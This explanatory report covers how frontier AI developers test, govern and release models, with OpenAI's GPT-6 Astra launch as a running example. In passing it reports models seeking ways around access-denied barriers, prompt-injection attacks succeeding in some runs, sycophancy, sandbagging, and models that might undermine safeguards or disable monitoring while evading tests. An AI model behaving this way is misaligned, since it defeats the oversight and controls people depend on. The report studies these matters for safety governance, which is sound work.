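# How frontier AI developers decide to release models: safety findings, market pressure and harm to users

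## How a frontier model is tested, documented and released

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Some of the abilities that make a model useful also make it dangerous. For example, a model that can help a biologist rescue a failed experiment can also help someone who is trying to grow a pathogen. Before a release, the developer therefore tests the model and adds safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting who may use it. The developer also publishes some of its findings. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to document how they manage the most serious risks, but the company still decides whether and how to release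 the model.

### One release, step by step

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a convenient release to follow because the company published dated notes about it for four weeks before launching it on September 3, 2026. It was also the first model OpenAI placed at its highest level of cyber risk, so the precautions were heavier than usual.

A frontier model learns first from a large body of text and other data, and then through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Testing starts well before launch. The first public sign of trouble came on August 7, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that expert assessments and several days of internal tests could not rule out that Astra had reached a capability threshold. Such a threshold is a specified level of dangerous ability that triggers required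 safeguards.

Employees use a model before customers do, and if the model can write and run code, this internal use is already a deployment with its own risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation (a check on whether it acts as its developer intends) before internal use, and then spent a period in restricted use before the company offered it more widely to staff as a coding agent. Such an evaluation is a launch-blocking test, meaning that a failure should stop the launch, in this case an internal one, until the developer fixes the fault. Software also monitored internal sessions in which Astra used tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the software flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it paged staff, who were expected to pause the work unless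 they established within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

Before a public launch, testers try to establish what a malicious user could do with the model and how well its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's standing policy on severe risks, describes the procedure. To measure dangerous abilities, OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since an attacker may find a way around refusals. It starts with automated tests, and for many of them it sets a score in advance that it treats as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. In one such test, Astra had to find errors that scientists with PhDs had planted in laboratory procedures from their own work. The test had 156 questions on 52 procedures. OpenAI set the threshold score at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts, and Astra scored 48.4%.

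When a model scores above the mark, experts may follow up with slower studies, which OpenAI calls deep dives. Whether the model has crossed a threshold is a judgment based on all the evidence, not the score alone. OpenAI also treats any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users tend to find better ways of drawing them out after release.

Other tests concern conduct. In one, the model ran into a barrier partway through an office task, such as an access-denied message, and was supposed to respect it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI reports 19% for Astra.

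Outside organizations repeat or extend some of this work. For Astra, the security firm Irregular took part in the cyber testing, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received pre-release versions of the model, including one that did not refuse requests. Gray Swan, which specializes in attacks on AI systems, tested whether instructions hidden in material the model reads could make it take harmful actions. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI promises independent evaluation of dangerous abilities only where it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible."

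Staff compile the results into a report on capabilities and, if the model appears to have crossed a threshold, a second report on safeguards. These go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. Leadership then decides. Two days before Astra's launch, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the threshold, that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections, and that it now believed those protections were sufficient.

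On launch day, OpenAI published Astra's system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, known faults and safeguards. On September 22 it corrected some of Astra's health scores after finding that it had set up the test wrongly, and a week later it added an appendix on a new product built on the model.

After launch, the developer monitors the model's behavior. Whenever Astra uses tools, OpenAI checks its reasoning and actions with classifiers, which are programs that sort activity into acceptable and suspect. If a classifier pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. In software connected directly to the model, the task stops. Employees, users, regulators or the press can also report problems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, includes a procedure for investigating these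 reports and deciding whether it must notify the authorities.

### The forms a release can take

A developer can open a finished model to the public in a general release, or do so in steps in a staged release, which leaves time between steps to catch problems. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company phases the geographic expansion of its models and products so that it has time for safety work on different languages and regions. A restricted release gives the model, or its most dangerous abilities, only to selected users. The developer can also keep the model for internal use only, or withdraw it after release.

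A single release can combine these forms. OpenAI released Astra to the public but limited its use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned a wider program for defenders later.

The form of release also affects how much testing a developer does beforehand. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a small private release to trusted testers can go ahead without the full assessment of dangerous capabilities if an internal body accepts the remaining risk. Some uses inside the company need the same acceptance of remaining risk as an outside release once the model has reached the relevant capability level. Google DeepMind calls these "high-risk internal deployments," such as using a model to automate AI research or to build the company's own security systems.

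A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls. If it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies other people hold, and those people may also be able to remove the safeguards.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI Leadership makes the final decision. The *Preparedness Framework* defines OpenAI Leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. It can also act without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster." The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can review its decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision.

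Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They judge whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and settle the development and release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can call for an outside review of the assessment and must approve the choice of reviewers. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both give explicit approval.

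Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Google's AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet, advises on long-term questions but does not clear individual models. Google DeepMind's safety framework is vaguer about who approves releases than the other two companies' policies. It assigns the acceptance of risk to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, called the governance section thin and the framework too dependent on internal judgment.

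At all three companies, the people who approve a release work for the company that stands to gain from it. OpenAI's board can overturn a decision after the fact, while Anthropic's board and Trust must consent beforehand, though only in the one case. The rules are also easier to change at some companies than at others. Anthropic's board must approve amendments to its policy, whereas OpenAI's amendments go through its usual process, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides.

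### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Readers of AI news meet three kinds of safety document, and it helps to know which question each one can answer.

A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it must do when it finds them. Developers revise these frameworks over time. The change log in Anthropic's policy lists nine versions issued between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework since May 2024. Anyone checking whether a company kept to its framework therefore has to find the version in force at the time.

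Each system card covers one release and appears with it. Google publishes model cards for the same purpose and puts the full results of its tests for severe risks in separate safety reports.

The risk report is Anthropic's own invention within this group. In it, Anthropic assesses the combined catastrophic risk from all its publicly released models and certain internal ones, and has to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It publishes a report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. A model launched the week after a report would have a system card at once but might not be covered by a risk report for half a year. To narrow that gap, Anthropic promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose main catastrophic risks it has already analyzed publicly.

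### Catastrophic risk and psychological harm

Most of these procedures exist to address catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or comparable damage. For example, a person with only basic scientific training might use a model to produce a known biological weapon. Developers set different thresholds for what counts as catastrophic. OpenAI's is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework it wrote for legal purposes includes a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Anthropic gives no figure and refers to existential threats and the destabilization of global systems.

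User-level psychological harm is harm to a person's mental state or safety through their own use of a model. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every night, it keeps agreeing that nobody else understands him, and he stops answering his friends. This involves no attack, and a capability test would not detect it. OpenAI does test for this kind of harm. For Astra, it simulated long conversations with difficult users and counted how many of the model's replies followed OpenAI's policies on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance (the company's term for unhealthy attachment to or dependence on a chatbot). But the Safety Advisory Group's review under the *Preparedness Framework* concerns severe harm as OpenAI defines it, and harm to a single user falls far below that threshold, so OpenAI handles it through other policies.

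### Four views of the decision

The terms "safety-focused" and "capability-focused" describe AI developers' decisions better than they describe the companies themselves. A decision is safety-focused when the developer gives up time, reach or performance to lower a risk, and capability-focused when it puts a stronger model into use sooner or more widely and accepts the risk that remains. One company can make both kinds within weeks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to secure its research systems, which set back its research. On September 3, it released Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but held that the safeguards made this acceptable.

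Whether such a trade is right depends on what should govern the release decision, and there are four main views on that. The first is that developers should release early and in steps, because real use exposes faults that laboratory tests will not find. The second is that they should decide in advance which abilities require which safeguards, and hold a model back until those safeguards are in place, whatever other developers do. The third is that they should judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other available models already pose, since a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to careless ones. The fourth is that no developer should judge its own release, and that regulators or independent auditors need the power to check or block the decision.

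## The case for releasing early and learning from use

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, watching how people use it, and applying the lessons to its safeguards and to the next model. The first argument for it is that public use exposes rare failures that testers would probably miss. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations. A thousand testers who each hold ten conversations would have about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. If the public holds 100 million conversations a day, the answer will appear about a thousand times daily. Members of the public also bring problems and states of mind that no tester thought to simulate.

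OpenAI has long said that its own experience supports releasing early and learning from use. After two years of giving outside developers access to its models, including the text model GPT-3, it reported insights into misuse that it "couldn't have gained" without real-world deployment. OpenAI concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, after a model built to work alone for long periods misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed.

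Early release also gives everyone outside the company time to adjust. In an early statement of its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or beats people at all cognitive tasks), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it lets people and governments work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low." For example, a bank that has already dealt with clumsy AI-written fraud is better prepared for more convincing fraud later.

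The case for early release assumes that AI improves in fairly even steps, as OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* acknowledges. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump. In that case, experience with weaker systems would teach little, and developers should treat each system with more caution than its abilities seem to warrant. It now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." But if a new model can do something dangerous that its predecessor could not do at all, years of experience with the predecessor will be little help. OpenAI grants part of this point when it describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive." The argument from adaptation also depends on small steps with time between them, so a developer that ships a large improvement every few weeks can't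 claim much support from it.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-known early attempt at something like this began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write coherent paragraphs but sometimes made errors, such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. It therefore released a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work.

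OpenAI released the larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. Between releases, OpenAI analyzed risks and benefits, as its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes, and four universities and research centers studied the full model before its public release. By August, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the delay could not have kept the technology from others for long.

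When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it published what it had learned. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detection software recognized about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse," but added that it could not be aware of every threat.

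Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." In its 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed its caution to its earlier view that AI would progress in sudden jumps. Miles Brundage, who contributed to the 2019 announcement and later headed OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025).

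The 2019 documents support Brundage's case well. OpenAI released a model in steps, studied each step and used the results to decide on the next one, which is very close to what it now calls iterative deployment. The harmless outcome doesn't prove that the caution was a mistake, since nobody knew the outcome in February 2019. The staged release also shows that a developer can learn a good deal about a model before the public has it, since the survey, the propaganda study and the detection work all took place before the full release.

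### Withheld benefits and stronger defenders

Delaying a release also withholds the model's benefits from people who would have used it well. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes this central to his argument in the company's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026). He expects widely available AI to speed up the search for cures and give every child a tutor, among other things, and he wants free versions to reach billions of people.

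How much a delay harms those people depends on what they already have. A student who waits a month for a better tutor can still use the current one, and loses only a month of the improvement. A patient whose treatment depends on a discovery that requires the new model could lose far more.

Zuckerberg also argues that wide access itself improves safety. Someone with sole access to a superhuman cybersecurity model could break into almost any system, but if everyone had the model, system owners would use it to find and repair weaknesses first. He points out that open-source software has often become more secure because many people can inspect it. On this view, the most dangerous course is for a few laboratories to keep powerful models to themselves, because nobody else would have the means to check them.

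He argues against slowing American releases "even by a month" because rivals copy innovations within months. That makes even a two-month lead extremely valuable, he writes, and a delay at home lets foreign models catch up. He considers falling behind in AI overall a greater danger to national security than almost any specific problem that could arise along the way.

Yet Zuckerberg also concedes in his essay that where American companies lead by more than a few months, taking longer over new risks may lead to safer results. He proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, so that engineers can repair critical systems before the public release. This proposal addresses a weakness in his argument. A model may find a flaw in minutes, while a hospital may need weeks to install the fix, and equal access during those weeks favors the attacker. Defenders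 therefore need strong models before everyone else does. OpenAI and Anthropic took roughly this approach to the cyber abilities of Astra and Mythos in 2026.

### What a delay costs the developer

Developers have commercial reasons to release early. Customers can switch quickly when a rival launches something better. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a poor reception for several Claude models and a good one for Astra. Winning new users early also matters, because someone who has connected their email and calendar to one company's assistant has less reason to try another. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that this kind of race can drive reckless decisions, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The same article,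 however, reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. This suggests that restraint can win customers, although the dispute was about military use rather than a delayed release.

Investors add to the pressure. When Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock listing in June 2026, a Fortune column (2026) described the move as an attempt to go public before OpenAI. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly on October 26, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The co-founders will jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Outside investors would therefore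 struggle to force a launch, but a falling share price could still make it harder to raise money and keep staff.

Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Spread evenly, that $70 billion is $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than the company's entire third-quarter revenue. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to about $5 billion of short-term computing. Most such bills are due whether or not a new model is on sale.

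Delaying a model by a week costs the developer the extra revenue the model would have brought in, minus whatever customers spend later instead. For Anthropic, that is far less than a week's total revenue, which averaged about $1.3 billion in a quarter when revenue was $17 billion. That total comes from everything Anthropic sells, and customers keep paying for the existing models while they wait.

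Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's growth over the previous quarter at about 45%, which means that average weekly revenue rose from roughly $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion. If a single new model caused all of that growth, and launching it a week late would have delayed the whole rise by a week, Anthropic would have lost about $0.4 billion over the quarter. That is a rough upper limit, and it is less than a third of the headline figure. If the model caused a quarter of the growth, the loss would be about $100 million.

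Those figures hold only if customers wait. If a rival launches in the same week and some customers leave for good, the company keeps losing revenue after the delay ends. A weak quarter just before a listing could also lower the share price. Still, a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue can afford to delay a release by a week, and probably by several. Zuckerberg has said that Meta held back its own AI, Muse, for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026).

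### Harms that come to light too late

Learning from release works best when a harm is visible, reversible and quickly reported. If a model writes faulty code, for example, the program crashes and the programmer complains. The developer then corrects the model, and few people suffer much in the meantime.

Deliberate misuse is harder to detect. A fraudster who uses a model has reason to hide it, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. This weakens OpenAI's finding of no strong evidence of misuse after nine months of GPT-2, because the finding covers only people who left traces, and the most skilled attackers are the least likely to leave any.

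Market pressure discourages harms that buyers notice, but people may not notice that they have become dependent on a chatbot. A lonely man who talks to one every night may rate it highly. Zuckerberg argues that people won't adopt AI agents they don't trust, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinize them, developers will have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals' interests. He made a similar case in September, when he said that market forces and competition would push companies to make their models safe, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. But people also adopt products that are bad for them. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, accuses him of having spent the 2010s addicting teenagers to Meta's social media with little thought for the consequences. Whether or not that charge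 is fair, an addictive product would also be popular, so popularity doesn't show that a product serves its users' interests.

Other harms can't be undone. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model in 2025, but people had already had conversations with it. Once a model's weights are published, the developer can't withdraw it at all. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

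Biological weapons are the hardest case for this view. Zuckerberg notes that malicious people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem. He wants developers to keep reducing the risk and governments to control the physical materials, and says that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy." For a pathogen that spreads, the first harmful example could be a pandemic. The record he cites also comes from a period when few people had the necessary skill, and a capable model might change that. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that when the essay appeared, Meta said it was publishing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer. Meta could not recall those weights if it later changed its strategy.

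### Learning from a restricted release

Critics of early release can accept that use teaches things that tests miss and still argue that a developer can learn much of the same from a small group of users. OpenAI's own evidence from July 2026 supports them. Limited, monitored use inside the company exposed failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, strengthened the safeguards and then restored limited access. The episode supports iterative deployment, as the company says, but it didn't involve the public.

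If a model's risks become unacceptable, OpenAI's 2025 statement allows the company to restrict the model to trusted users or constrained settings, or to release its outputs without the model itself. Restricted release is therefore compatible with iterative deployment, and the disagreement is over how quickly to widen access.

A small group of trusted users does miss some problems. A thousand of them would probably never see the fault in the earlier example, which appears once in 100,000 conversations. They are also likely to be professionals or employees, so a developer may learn a lot from them about how a model handles long programming tasks but very little about how it affects a frightened teenager. To learn about such effects, a developer needs a broader range of users, long observation and some way to detect harm that users don't report.

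The case for early release is weaker for biological and cyber capabilities. Experts can measure these without a public launch, and successful attackers won't report what they did, so a public release adds a lot of risk and comparatively little knowledge.

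## The case for fixed safety thresholds

If experts can measure a dangerous ability before launch, a developer can also decide before launch how to respond to the result. Such a rule usually takes the form "if a model can do X, the company may not release it without safeguard Y." For example, if a model can guide someone with basic training through making a known pathogen, the company may not release it until it has shown that its filters block such help. The rule is based on absolute risk, which is the risk a model poses after safeguards, regardless of what other developers do. Because the rule requires safeguards rather than banning abilities, a company that builds good safeguards early may lose no time.

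Supporters of fixed safety thresholds want a company to set them years ahead because they think the company will judge poorly once it has a finished model. By then it has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to launch. Results near a threshold are often ambiguous, and most people involved have reasons to read them in favor of release. People who set the threshold two years earlier don't know which model will cross it or what the delay will cost.

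When a rule is set early, engineers also know what they will have to build. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz argues that a company must track risks long before they become problems. OpenAI says it published the first version of its policy in December 2023, well before its models came near the abilities it covers, so that it could plan its response. When its models approached the threshold for biology in June 2025, it announced which safeguards it would strengthen.

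Many developers have since adopted policies of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One shared element is a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three "tracked categories" of ability. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical when it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent.

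| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help once someone connects it to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack by itself |
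| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model reaches Critical cyber capability if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it can find and develop, without human help, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended systems that people depend on. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The second is that the model can devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against ..." when given only a general goal.

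OpenAI's obligations at High depend on the category. In all three, it must secure the model during development. For biological and cyber abilities, it must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. For cyber ability, it must also have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against the intentions of its developer or user, before large-scale internal use. This is because a model that can hack might disable the monitoring that OpenAI's other protections depend on.

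At the Critical threshold, OpenAI's duties begin during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It can then resume work under safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this more broadly, as a commitment to pause development once a model reached the threshold.

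To judge whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well those safeguards work, and a threshold the safeguards must meet. They consider malicious users and misaligned models separately.

OpenAI can argue that malicious users won't be able to get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before the harm grows too large, or that only trustworthy people will have access. If the concern is a misaligned model, OpenAI can argue that the model can't do the harm alone, that its values or its obedience to instructions would keep it from doing so, that human and automated oversight would stop it, or that it lacks the necessary access. One convincing argument for each route to harm can be enough. The evidence might include how often hired attackers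 succeed or how quickly staff close a newly found loophole.

The safeguards report gives the results and estimates the remaining risk, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. The group also considers what other companies' models already make possible. A separate clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker protections.

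On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a rewrite of the whole rulebook. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement. The posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page don't include one, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, uses the same three categories and two levels.

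OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework for this. A new threshold could be set at that stage, where it would apply months before anyone decided on a release, when the company had spent less on the model and would find it easier to stop.

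### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's framework. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but offered little that a search engine didn't. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree.

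Each level had matching safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had in place, until the safeguards caught up. This was the clearest promise to stop that any leading developer had made by then. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026.

In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described its plans for ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not yet needed. To prevent misuse, it planned to vary access by type of user, screen questions and answers in real time, review past conversations more slowly for signs of danger, and respond quickly when someone found a way around the safeguards. To protect the model weights, it planned many controls, including requiring more than one person to approve access.

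Anthropic first used these protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. It activated ASL-3 as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, the same day under the ASL-2 standard.

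Anthropic released the model with the stronger safeguards and did not have to act on its promise to pause. The rule should work this way when a company prepares in time. But we can't tell from this release whether Anthropic would have held back a valuable model if the safeguards had not been ready.

### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They describe abilities that could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. They largely overlap with OpenAI's categories but also cover harmful manipulation, which OpenAI handles outside its framework.

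Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions in September 2025 to identify the threats that need the strictest governance and mitigation. It applies some safeguards during normal development, before a model reaches a critical level. Its risk assessment includes a systematic search for risks, a broad analysis of the model's abilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, it added another type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain areas.

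Google DeepMind's approach differs from Anthropic's old policy and OpenAI's Critical level mainly in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic promised to pause if it lacked the matching safeguards, and OpenAI must halt until it has specified them. Google DeepMind relies more on judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That makes it easier to respond sensibly to an unexpected case, but harder for an outsider to show that the company has broken its own rule.

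### Vague thresholds and worn-out tests

OpenAI's thresholds also leave a lot to judgment. The AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether it must help one novice in 10,000 or all of them. The High cyber threshold requires a model to automate attacks, although AI could make human attackers far more effective before it could automate their attacks.

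The post criticizes the safeguards more harshly, because OpenAI never defines how sure it must be that they work. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon. Someone who makes 100 attempts, each with the same independent chance of success, has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI could reasonably decide that the filter is sufficient only when combined with a ban after a person's third attempt. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficient. It gives many examples of suitable evidence but no general standard for how strong that evidence must be.

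More precise rules can fail too. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin of a sixfold increase in scale, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous ability. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin and that its methods could not confidently predict it. In 2023, nobody knew enough to choose a good number, and a company that holds itself to a bad one may end up measuring the wrong thing.

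The tests also become less informative as models improve. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra scored 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym. A perfect score shows that a model is at least as strong as the test can measure, but if its successor also scores 100%, the test can't show how much stronger the successor is. ExploitGym can still measure improvement, but models may soon reach its maximum score too.

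Harder tests only partly solve this, because most tests measure the danger indirectly. If a model can't answer a virologist's practical questions, it probably can't help a novice make a biological weapon, so a cheap question-and-answer test is enough to clear it. Once a model can answer them all, the company needs slow and expensive studies to find out whether a novice could succeed with its help. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's first threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

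A model might also do worse on a test than it could, or behave better during testing than it otherwise would. OpenAI calls deliberate underperformance "sandbagging" and says it will either find ways to overcome it or assume the model has the highest plausible level of ability. The AI Lab Watch post argues that a model could try to undermine its safeguards so rarely that it never did so during testing. Passing behavior tests is therefore weak evidence that a very capable model is safe.

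Thresholds still work in some areas. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day, placing Astra at High for self-improvement and Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Under the framework as written, however, this difference triggers only security requirements, and both models were already at Critical for cybersecurity, which demands more.

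Safeguards can also remain testable after ability tests have stopped being useful. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) found that an early variant of the model, with OpenAI's separate filters turned off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full set of production safeguards had refused throughout. The testers found the weakness before launch without needing to know exactly how dangerous the model was.

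### The developer as author and judge

The most serious problem with company thresholds is that the company writes them, interprets them and can change them. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. After the change, it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders under a state's influence. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Such insiders are difficult to protect against, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to leave that protection for a later level, but the timing fits critics' concern that companies will loosen their own rules when they are about to have to meet them.

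In an earlier, less serious case, Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It also said that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as giving it several attempts and counting the best. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that this would prevent rushed work.

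In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised that qualified outsiders would audit its test results. According to the AI Lab Watch post, OpenAI ignored that promise and, in the second version, replaced it with outside testing where OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. The post's author considers the new wording weaker but more honest, and expects OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wants. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

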